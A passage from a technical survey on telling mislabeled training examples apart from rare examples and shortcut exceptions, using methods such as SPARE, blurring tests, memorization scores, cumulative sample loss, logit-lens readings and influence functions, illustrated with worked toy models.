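3. Train on batches that include examples from small clusters more often.

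On Waterbirds, SPARE raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6%. Yang and colleagues also tried it on a nine-class subset of ImageNet with no previously labeled shortcuts. They looked at the clusters and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as a result. Resampling raised accuracy on the affected frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%.

These experiments did not add wrong labels. The early stop would prevent most memorization, but SPARE uses the disputed label to assign each example to a class. It would put the cow labeled "camel" in the camel class and cluster it with camels on grass, because the model outputs "cow" for both. In the example with 5% exceptions and 5% wrong labels, half of this small cluster would be mislabeled. If each class had two clusters and SPARE sampled from both equally, about a quarter of the examples in each training batch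 would have wrong labels.

A finer clustering might separate the two groups, because the early scores in the two-feature model are 4.7 for the mislabeled cow and 0.7 for the camel. SPARE would then give the mislabeled cluster extra weight because it is small. An overseer who inspected the clusters before resampling could remove that cluster instead.

### Blurring images after training

In August 2026, Kumar proposed a test for trained networks. It blurs every training image enough to remove fine detail while keeping colors and large shapes, then flags the images for which the network's prediction changes. The test requires only two predictions per image and no score cut-off.

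| Waterbirds training group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged about 70% of the bias-conflicting images. But the other groups are so much larger that only 169 of the 462 flagged images were bias-conflicting, a precision of 36.6%. Rebalancing the training data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true groups. These results come from one dataset, one random seed and one amount of blur.

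Kumar attributes the flips to memorization, arguing that blurring destroys the image-specific details that the network uses to fit the exceptions. But the same network correctly classified 57.3% of waterbirds on land and 77.8% of landbirds on water in the test set, which it could not have memorized, so it must have learned something general about birds. Blurring may instead make the bird harder to recognize while leaving the background clear. If so, the test would work poorly when the shortcut is a fine texture.

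Kumar added no wrong labels, and the test would probably not distinguish wrong labels from exceptions. Suppose the network has memorized "camel" for the mislabeled cow on grass. If blurring removes the details that led to that answer, the network returns to "cow" and the test flags the image. The answer for a correctly labeled camel on grass can change from "camel" to "cow" in the same way. If 5% of the bias-aligned Waterbirds images had wrong labels and blurring changed the answer for 70% of those mislabeled images, the test would flag about 159 of them, nearly as many as the 169 exceptions it found.

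The formula for the flag doesn't include the label, but by this stage the label has already shaped the network's answer. DENEB avoids this by not training its biased network on high-loss examples. (Measures of memorization have a similar ambiguity. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, adapted one that people normally use to find wrong labels, the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on itself, to look for exceptions instead.)

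### Several shortcuts

A dataset can contain more than one shortcut. In the UrbanCars data that Yang and colleagues used, both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, predict whether a car is urban or rural. Countering one of these shortcuts can make a network rely more on the other.

When Yang and colleagues built JTT's error set after one epoch, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on images with an unusual background and by 13.3 points on images with an unusual object. When they built it after two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points, so the model relied less on objects but more on backgrounds. With SPARE, which can form several clusters per class, the drops were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

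Entropy combines the effects of all the shortcuts into a single number. If an image of a car has a typical background but contains an unusual object, and the background is the stronger shortcut, the network can still be confident. DENEB would give the image little extra weight, even though it is an exception to the weaker shortcut. If the network's confident answer were wrong, an overseer could mistake a correct label for an error. Repeating the test after countering the stronger shortcut might reveal the weaker one, but DENEB's published experiments each involved a single known shortcut.

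### No shortcut

If there is no shortcut, the biased network learns the easier part of the intended task. In the two-feature model, all the entropies would be equal, so DENEB would sample every example equally often. But real examples vary in difficulty, and the ones with high entropy would be ambiguous, rare or complex. Sampling these more often could help with the rare ones, but it would also emphasize images that have no single correct label. Confident disagreement between the network and a label would be stronger evidence that the label is wrong, because the confidence would come from the intended feature.

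An overseer needs to know whether the network has learned a shortcut. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for describing possible shortcuts in words. The method stops training at the epoch when the network is most confident in its misclassifications, then uses another model to caption images that the network assigns to a class, both correctly and incorrectly. It ranks the words that recur in these captions by how closely they match what is distinctive about the class. On Waterbirds, the top words included "tree" and "forest" for landbirds and "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds.

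The method can also suggest that a shortcut is not the problem. A network trained on ImageNet often confused nails with mushrooms, but the words associated with nails, such as "metal" and "rusted", described nails themselves. Ciranni and colleagues looked at the images and found that many of the nails and mushrooms had the same shape, a bulge on top of a thin body. They concluded that the network had seen too few examples to tell the two apart.

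They did not add wrong labels to their data, and such labels could falsely suggest a shortcut. If annotators label many cows on grass "camel", a network that correctly recognizes cows will appear to misclassify them. The captions for these images will mention grass, as will the captions for correctly labeled cows, so "grass" could rank highly even if the network ignores it. The full captions would help expose the wrong labels because they would describe cows rather than camels, but only if the captioning model does not itself identify the animal from the grass.

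## Measuring whether a label was memorized

An overseer can test whether a network has memorized a label by training it again without that example. If the new network still gives the label, the rest of the data supports it. If not, the first network must have learned the label from that one example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a memorization score. The score of example $i$ is

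$$\text{mem}_i = P_{\text{with}}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) - P_{\text{without}}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is a trained network's answer for example $i$ and $y_i$ is the assigned label. The first probability is for networks trained on the whole dataset, and the second is for networks trained on everything except example $i$. Both are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. If networks trained with the camel on grass call it "camel" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

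The average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that fits all its training labels but gets 75% of test examples right therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

### Why accurate networks memorize rare examples

Feldman argues that a network may need to memorize some labels to be accurate. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as brown camels in deserts and white camels. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of them are so rare that many appear in the dataset only once. A network that doesn't fit the label of the only white camel in the dataset will probably misclassify other white camels. How much this lowers accuracy depends on how common white camels are, and a single photograph isn't enough to determine that.

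Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs. White camels make up one in 10,000 of all photographs, and camels in fancy dress make up one in a million. The chance that the dataset contains exactly one is about 37% for white camels and 1% for camels in fancy dress. Memorizing a camel in fancy dress is almost useless, but when each kind appears only once, the network has no way to distinguish the useful example from the useless one. It therefore has to fit all such single examples to benefit from the useful ones.

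Feldman proves that each lone example a network fails to fit adds, on average, at least $\tau_1$ to its expected error:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation and $n$ is the number of training examples. This is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and failing to fit the lone examples adds about 7 points.

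The result extends to data with some wrong labels, as long as the assigned label of a lone example is still the most likely one. The network then does best to fit every lone label, including the wrong ones. But if one cow among thousands of correctly labeled cows is labeled "camel", memorizing that label can only hurt, because the network can learn the right answer from the others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how well the theory's settings match typical datasets.

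### Estimating the score with thousands of networks

Computing the score directly is impractical because each example needs its own set of networks trained without it, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, each example is in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200, so the same networks can be used to estimate both probabilities for every example.

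Random subsets change the score slightly when examples resemble each other. Suppose the dataset has two nearly identical white camels, and a network needs only one of them to recognize both. Leaving out one camel makes no difference, so the exact score is zero. With random subsets, the other camel is also missing 30% of the time, and the probabilities used above give a score of about 0.26. Two copies of a photograph with the same wrong label would lower each other's scores in the same way.

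On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some had wrong labels. The images with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its internal features, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than the full method, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The features came from a network that had already trained on every label, so most of the memorization was already in them. An overseer therefore has to leave an example out of the whole training run to measure whether its label was memorized.

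### Why a high score does not mean a wrong label

The probabilities in this table are invented, for a network that relies heavily on the background:

| Photograph | Label | Probability of the label, trained with it | Probability of the label, trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel in desert | "camel" (correct) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| The only white camel | "camel" (correct) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
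| Camel on grass | "camel" (correct) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Cow on grass | "camel" (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Camel on grass | "cow" (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

A high score means that the other examples don't predict the label, which is true of wrong labels but also of rare examples and exceptions to a shortcut. The last row gets a low score because the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Systematic errors can get low scores for a similar reason. If most birds are labeled "dog", the correctly labeled birds get the suspicious scores, as they do with AUM.

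Wrong labels may still score higher on average. In Kumar's blurring experiment, the network correctly classified 57.3% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. If it fitted all such birds in the training set, their average score would be about 0.43. A landbird on land labeled "waterbird" would probably score close to 1, because the network would rarely give that answer without training on that example. But some waterbirds on land would also score close to 1, so the difference in averages isn't enough to tell whether a particular photograph is mislabeled.

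### Looking for test examples that benefit

A correct label on a rare example should help the network classify similar examples, while a wrong label should not. Feldman and Zhang used the same networks to measure this, comparing accuracy on each test example between networks trained with a given example and networks trained without it. If networks trained on the white camel recognize a white camel in the test set 60% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 20% of the time, the training example has an influence of 0.40 on that test example.

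Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label, in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy, which fell from 76.1% to 73.5%.

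Such a pair gives an overseer good evidence that a resisted label is worth keeping, especially if a person can see the resemblance, as people could in most pairs. But influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. If the same annotator labeled both photographs, both labels could contain the same mistake, and the wrong label would then appear to help.

The absence of a pair is much weaker evidence. At most 5.6% of the 18,099 memorized images in CIFAR-100 were in a pair, and the rest can't all be mislabeled. Memorizing a photograph of a white camel has no measurable benefit if the test set contains no white camels, and *SoK* (2023), a review of memorization research, notes that only some memorized examples have a significant effect on any test example. An overseer could make the test more informative by collecting more photographs like the disputed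 one and checking their labels.

### Cumulative sample loss and other cheap substitutes

Few overseers can train thousands of networks, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need only one. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, use cumulative sample loss (CSL), the sum of an example's loss over all of training:

$$\text{CSL}(x, y) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell(w_t; x, y)$$

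where $w_t$ are the network's parameters at step $t$. For the two photographs in the AUM example, counting only the two scores given for each, the bird labeled "dog" has a CSL of 6.7 over four epochs and the hard dog 2.0. The training run computes these losses anyway, so the score costs almost nothing.

Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about training, a group's average CSL sets an upper limit on its average memorization score, so a group with low CSL has little memorization. The theorem doesn't imply that a group with high CSL has a high memorization score, and it doesn't apply to single examples.

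They also compared CSL with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. The correlation was 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.64 on ImageNet. Among the most memorized tenth of CIFAR-100, however, it was only 0.40, and among the 50,000 most memorized ImageNet images it was 0.21. CSL separates memorized examples from typical ones, but it is a poor guide to the order of the most memorized, which are the ones an overseer is likely to dispute. (The paper emphasizes cosine similarity, which is 0.93 and 0.94 for these two groups. That measure is high for almost any two lists of large positive numbers.)

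CSL is very good at finding uniform errors. With between 1% and 10% of labels changed at random, its AUC was about 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while SSFT's was 0.94 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 to 0.89 on CIFAR-100. These figures compare wrong labels with all correct ones, most of which are easy, so they don't measure how well CSL separates wrong labels from rare examples. CSL is also a sum of losses, so by Fazla and Hashemi's argument, a shortcut raises the score of every correctly labeled exception.

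On the original CIFAR-100, the images with the highest CSL included duplicates with different labels, such as "crab" and "spider". These label errors are unusually easy to identify because, if each image has one correct label, at least one of the two labels is wrong, whatever the network has learned.

Other substitutes also summarize a single training run. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy average how sharply the loss curves around an example (*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*). *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* adds up how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) makes its predictions after 0.2 to 0.4 of an epoch, using about 1/150 of the compute needed to train 100 comparison models.

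### The belief that networks learn correct labels first

Most of these substitutes work because memorized labels usually take longer to learn. It isn't obvious that they should. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, and standard networks still fitted all or nearly all of them. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels, although it slowed as the share of random labels rose.

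In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. With real data, it got many of the same examples right every time and many others wrong every time, so only some examples fitted an easily learned pattern. With random inputs, all examples were about equally hard. When they made between 20% and 80% of the labels random, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. The network had first learned patterns shared by the correctly labeled examples, then memorized the rest.

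*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts a mathematical explanation that applies to deep networks without nonlinear steps. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, and random labels produce only weak correlations.

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out examples peaks, is based on this order. An overseer can then compare the network's answers with the training labels before the network has memorized the wrong ones, as would have been possible at epoch 5 of the MNIST experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping could improve a network that had no other protection against overfitting, but wasn't necessarily useful on CIFAR-10. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also slows memorization without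 much harm to accuracy on real data.

### When a network fits wrong labels first

In May 2026, Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu reported the opposite order in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, with accuracy on wrong labels rising before accuracy on correct ones. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Each network trained on half of the 12,769 possible sums, some labeled with random wrong answers, and every update used the whole training set (full-batch training). The difference in speed was modest, but it appeared with several training algorithms and was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

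Liu and Lu explain this by how much each update reduces the average loss on correctly and wrongly labeled examples. A full-batch update follows the sum of all gradients, and the gradients of the correct and wrong labels partly conflict. At the start, the update still reduced the loss on both groups, but by more per example for the smaller group of wrong labels. With small batches, each update uses different wrong labels, so the reduction in loss on a particular wrong label doesn't build up, and the effect weakens or disappears.

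The task itself may also contribute to the gap. No two correct sums that start with 5 have the same answer, so no other correct sum starting with 5 supports the correct label in 5 + 7 = 12, but 5 + 35 = 40 supports the wrong label in 5 + 7 = 40. A network that at first associates each number separately with answers would therefore learn the wrong label slightly more easily. This would also explain why the gap was larger with fewer wrong labels, since more of the supporting sums are then labeled correctly.

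The paper reports the same order on MNIST, but this evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one full-batch update. At that point it was giving a wrong digit for about 97% of the images. A randomly chosen wrong label matches a wrong answer one time in nine, which gives

$$\frac{100 - 2.86}{9} \approx 10.8\%$$

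A network that had memorized nothing would get the same result. The figures for 20% wrong labels fit this calculation equally well. After the second update, the network again matched a larger share of the correct labels (46.29%) than of the wrong ones (6.47%), as is usual.

The arithmetic result shows when networks can fail to learn correct labels before wrong ones. These networks fitted their whole training set long before they did well on unseen sums. Early in training they had not found the rule, so they had no more basis for predicting correct labels than wrong ones. On photographs, networks learn correct labels earlier because many of the correctly labeled examples share patterns that a network finds quickly.

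Any score that relies on early epochs, such as AUM, CSL or the epoch in which a network first learns a label, is informative about the label only if the network has learned something general by then. Otherwise, a ranking could even put correct labels below wrong ones. An overseer can guard against this by checking accuracy on held-out examples over the epochs that the score covers and excluding those where it is near chance. An overseer could also test directly whether the network fits correct labels before wrong ones by planting some wrong labels, as AUM does, and recording when the network fits them.

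This check worked in Du and colleagues' experiments on four-digit addition. They trained a small language model on a dataset in which 5% of the answers were wrong. By step 4,000, the model gave the true sum for nearly all of the mislabeled problems, and after step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers. Until it began memorizing, it gave the true sum for mislabeled problems about as often as for unseen ones, so its held-out accuracy indicated how far to trust it when it disagreed with a label.

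### Finding the correct answer inside the network

Even after a network has memorized a wrong label, it may still compute the correct answer internally. Liu and Lu tested this on networks that had trained with 80% wrong labels. In a network that has learned modular addition, each hidden unit's weights form a roughly periodic wave across the 113 numbers. The researchers separated this wave from the rest of the weights:

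1. For each hidden unit, find the strongest frequency in its output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in the unit's input and output weights, and discard the rest.
3. Run the network with the filtered weights.

The filtered network was almost perfect on unseen sums, while the discarded part could still reproduce many of the wrong labels. The network had learned the rule, but the adjustments for the wrong labels hid it. A similar filter worked less well on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. The filter lowered the share of wrong labels the transformer reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on unseen sums from 76.8% to 87.8%.

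Du and colleagues found correct answers inside language models without changing the weights. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what answer that layer would produce. On mislabeled addition problems, the next-to-last layer gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

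The researchers also studied questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A model that has memorized a wrong answer doesn't need to work out who the mentor is, but it apparently still does. Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal state made it worse at both reproducing memorized wrong answers and answering new questions. In the addition model, memorization worked through small changes to existing units. One unit normally responded strongly to sums like 3536 + 4028. After the model memorized 6108 instead of 7564 as the answer to that sum, the unit's response to that one problem dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the responses from before memorization sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce wrong labels but left its accuracy on new problems at 100%.

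### Using internal answers when nobody knows the rule

The researchers could check every internal answer in these experiments because they knew the rule, but an overseer with a disputed label usually doesn't know it. Liu and Lu's frequency filter depends on knowing that the solution is periodic, and someone who knows that the task is modular addition can do the sum without the filter. Liu and Lu also tried a method that assumes no such structure, which ranks hidden units by how much they can affect the output and keeps the top ones. It improved accuracy much less than the frequency filter did, and it needed correctly labeled examples to decide how many units to keep.

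The logit lens requires neither the rule nor any labels, but it doesn't show which layer to trust. Du and colleagues could tell that the next-to-last layer contained the better answer because they had the true sums. They also trained simple classifiers to read answers from the internal state, and training those classifiers requires correct answers.

If the network has learned a shortcut, even an accurate reading of an intermediate layer is ambiguous, as with the blurring test. When an intermediate layer indicates "cow" and the last layer outputs "camel", the photograph may show a cow mislabeled as a camel, or a camel on grass whose correct label the network has memorized. The intermediate reading shows what the network's general rule predicts, but not whether that rule is the intended one.

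A trusted set could make such readings usable. The overseer would include some of its correctly labeled examples in training, choosing ones whose labels the network is slow to learn. If the internal answers on these examples are usually wrong, the network's rule fails on cases of this kind, and the overseer shouldn't use an internal answer to overrule a disputed label. The overseer could also put wrong labels on other trusted examples and measure how often the internal answer is still correct. Neither study tried this, and both used small networks with randomly chosen wrong answers. If the supervisor's errors are systematic, the network could learn them as part of its general rule, and the internal answers would then repeat them.

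## Tracing a disagreement to training examples with influence functions

The memorization score compares networks trained with and without an example, which takes many training runs. An influence function estimates the same kind of effect from the gradients of a single trained network. It can also estimate how one example affects the prediction on another, so an overseer can look for the training photographs that pushed the network toward "cow" when the label is "camel". *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from statistics into deep learning.

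### From a small change in weight to a change in loss

Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, meaning an input and its label. Training on $n$ examples searches for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss. The derivation gives one example slightly more weight and follows the consequences:

1. Add $\epsilon L(z, \theta)$ to the average loss, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. The best parameters move from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta + \Delta$.
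2. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The average loss has a gradient of zero at $\hat\theta$ and about $H\Delta$ at $\hat\theta + \Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The added term contributes about $\epsilon \nabla L(z)$, so $H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z) \approx 0$.
3. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$.
4. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$.
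5. By the chain rule, the loss on another example $z'$ changes by $\nabla L(z')^\top \Delta$.

The influence of $z$ on $z'$ is then

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

and removing $z$ raises the loss on $z'$ by about $I(z, z')/n$. With this sign, a positive influence means that the training example supports the label in $z'$, and a negative one means that it works against it. Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they track what happens when an example gains weight. Later papers use both conventions.

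The Hessian describes how quickly the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. The same gradient from one example moves the parameters much further along a direction that the other examples barely constrain than along one they constrain strongly.

For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{14}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving for $H^{-1}\nabla L(z')$ iteratively, using products of the Hessian with vectors. They do this once for each $z'$ and then compare the result with every training gradient.

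### An example with one weight

Suppose a model classifies 100 photographs by background alone. Its score is $f = ws$, with $s = +1$ for grass and $s = -1$ for desert, and a positive score means "cow". The label matches the background in 90 photographs. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.9, which happens at $w = \log 9 \approx 2.20$.

At this point, the gradient is −0.1 for each matching photograph and +0.9 for each of the other ten, and these sum to zero. The Hessian is a single number, $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The table compares the estimated effects of removing one of the ten with the exact effects of refitting the model:

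| Quantity | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight $w$ | 0.9 / (100 × 0.09) = +0.100 | +0.105 |
| Loss on the removed photograph | 0.9 × 0.100 = +0.090 | +0.095 |
| Loss on a cow on grass labeled "cow" | −0.1 × 0.100 = −0.010 | −0.010 |

The second row is the photograph's self-influence, $I(z, z) = 0.9^2/0.09 = 9$, divided by 100. A matching photograph has a self-influence of 0.11. The ten photographs that don't match could be camels on grass, labeled correctly, or cows on grass, mislabeled "camel". Both kinds have a self-influence of 9 in a model that uses only the background.

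### Self-influence on exceptions to a shortcut

Self-influence is a standard way to find wrong labels, because a model can usually predict an ordinary example's label correctly even when that example is left out of training. Jung and colleagues tested whether it also finds exceptions to a shortcut, using Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and the BFFHQ face photographs. In each dataset, they selected the examples with the highest self-influence, taking as many as there were exceptions. In most cases, fewer than 25% of the selected examples were exceptions.

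They attribute this to the features that exceptions share with the rest of their class. A seagull photographed in a desert still looks like the seagulls photographed at sea, and a trained network makes some use of that resemblance, but a mislabeled image has no such resemblance to the class named by its label.

Self-influence grows with the square of the gradient. In the two-feature model, the squared gradient is 0.98 for the mislabeled cow and 0.45 for the camel on grass, at the margins of −4.7 and −0.7 calculated earlier. If the network then learns to use shape and the camel's margin rises to 2, its squared gradient falls to 0.014.

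Jung and colleagues therefore keep the network from learning the intended feature. They train it for only five epochs with generalized cross-entropy, the loss LfF uses for its first network, and then compute self-influence. They call the result bias-conditioned self-influence. The table gives the share of selected examples that were exceptions. Both columns use networks trained for five epochs, so the difference comes from the loss.

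| Dataset | Exceptions in the data | Precision, ordinary loss | Precision, biased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 41.1% | 69.5% |

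The biased loss did worse only on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions. Keeping only the examples selected in three separate runs raised precision further, by about 16 points on average. On Waterbirds, 64% of the remaining examples were exceptions, and fine-tuning an ordinary classifier with extra emphasis on them raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%.

This method finds exceptions by making the network treat them as wrong labels, so it can't separate the two. Jung and colleagues did not add wrong labels. If they had, many of those labels would probably have scored just as high, and the fine-tuning would have reinforced them. Comparing scores from an early, biased network with scores from a later one might help. A score that starts high and falls as the network learns the intended feature suggests an exception, while one that stays high suggests a wrong label or a very hard example.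 The later network must not have memorized the label, though, because memorizing it also shrinks the gradient and so lowers the score.

### Influence on a trusted set

An overseer with a trusted set of examples, whose labels are known to be correct, can add up a training example's influence on all of them. If the total is negative, removing the training example should lower the loss on the trusted set, so its label is probably wrong. Unlike self-influence, this method compares the disputed label with checked ones, but the result depends on which examples are in the trusted set.

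The two-feature model shows how, using the strengths from before (2 for shape, 3 for background) and weights of zero. If we ignore the Hessian, a training example's influence on a trusted one is, up to a constant factor,

$$y\,y'\,(2\,t\,t' + 3\,s\,s')$$

where $y$ is the label, $t$ the true animal and $s$ the background, each +1 or −1, and the primes mark the trusted example. The table gives averages over three trusted sets whose labels are all correct. The last two columns include the Hessian for training data with 5% exceptions.

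| Trusted set | Camel on grass, "camel" | Cow on grass, "camel" | Camel, with Hessian | Cow, with Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | −1.0 | −5.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| 5% exceptions | −0.7 | −4.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 50% exceptions | +2.0 | −2.0 | +10.0 | −0.5 |

If the trusted set has no exceptions, no trusted example supports the camel's label, and the camel looks like a labeling error when influence is computed without the Hessian. A random sample with 5% exceptions gives scores of −0.7 and −4.7, which equal the margins after the first training step, so checking the sample's labels by hand would add no information beyond the margin. Without the Hessian, the camel's score becomes positive only when more than one in six trusted examples is an exception.

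The Hessian helps because few training photographs constrain the direction in which exceptions differ from the rest. $H^{-1}$ gives that direction more weight, so a few trusted exceptions are enough to support the camel. Many practical methods simplify or omit the Hessian, and can lose this advantage.

Jung and colleagues avoided trusted sets because collecting an unbiased one requires knowing the shortcut in advance. They instead measured influence on the training set itself, but this measure's precision fell as training continued. The derivation suggests that this happens because the gradients of the training examples sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, which makes every example's total influence on the training set zero.

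A trusted set can also contain the supervisor's errors. If the person checking the labels also mistakes a camel on grass for a cow, correct labels on similar photographs will look wrong when judged against the set. It is safer to include unusual combinations deliberately and have someone other than the original annotator check them.

### Retrieving the examples behind the model's answer

An overseer can also pair the disputed photograph with the network's answer, "cow", and rank the training examples by their influence on the loss for that pair. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's own prediction in this way. A high positive score means the model would be less confident in its answer without that training example.

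If the top examples show the same kind of animal as the disputed photograph, they support the model's answer. If they share only the grass, the network is probably using a shortcut. The two-feature model, again without the Hessian, gives these influences on the answer "cow" for a disputed photograph taken on grass:

| Correctly labeled training photograph | If the disputed animal is a cow | If it is a camel |
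|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +5 | +1 |
| Camel in desert | +5 | +1 |
| Cow in desert | −1 | −5 |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −5 |

Cows on grass top the list in both cases, so the overseer has to check whether those cows resemble the disputed animal or only its surroundings. Cows in deserts are more informative because they share no background with the photograph. Their influence against the answer "cow" is much stronger when the animal is a camel.

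The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) makes it easier to see what the photographs have in common. It scores a training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query image's, then calculates how much each pixel of the training image affects that score. In one test, on a training image of a person and a dog, the person's region mattered most when the query showed a person, and the dog's region mattered most when it showed a dog. For a disputed photograph, an overseer could see whether the highlighted region of a training image is the cow or the grass around it. Bacha and George report that the method exposed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods missed.

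Maps that only highlight regions of the disputed photograph are less useful for finding wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that such maps highlighted a background that researchers had made into a shortcut, but that the maps for a training image looked similar whether the model had trained on its correct label or a wrong one. A person also has to recognize the shortcut in the map, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that explanations may not reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

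Looking at many retrieved examples is better than looking at only the first. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied what makes language models state high or low confidence in an answer. They compared training texts about the question with texts that merely contained expressions of confidence, which is similar to comparing the animal with the background. For OLMo2-13B, the single most influential text was usually one that contained expressions of confidence, but the texts about the question scored higher when they averaged ten texts of each kind.

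Unusual training examples can also rank high for many queries, because examples with a high loss have large gradients. Cosine similarity reduces this effect by ignoring the gradient's length.

### When the estimate departs from retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the average loss is strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, but the estimates can be very good when both hold. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression to MNIST, then refitted it without each of the 500 most influential images in turn. The actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

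If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and if it curves downward, the estimate can have the wrong sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. In the one-weight model, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 would reduce the self-influence from 9 to 4.3, even though the effect of removing the photograph does not change.

In large models, damping can also hide most of the Hessian's structure. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, argue that these models have almost no curvature in most directions. The damped Hessian is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence function does little more than compare gradients. In the trusted-set table, that would mean moving from the last two columns to the two before them.

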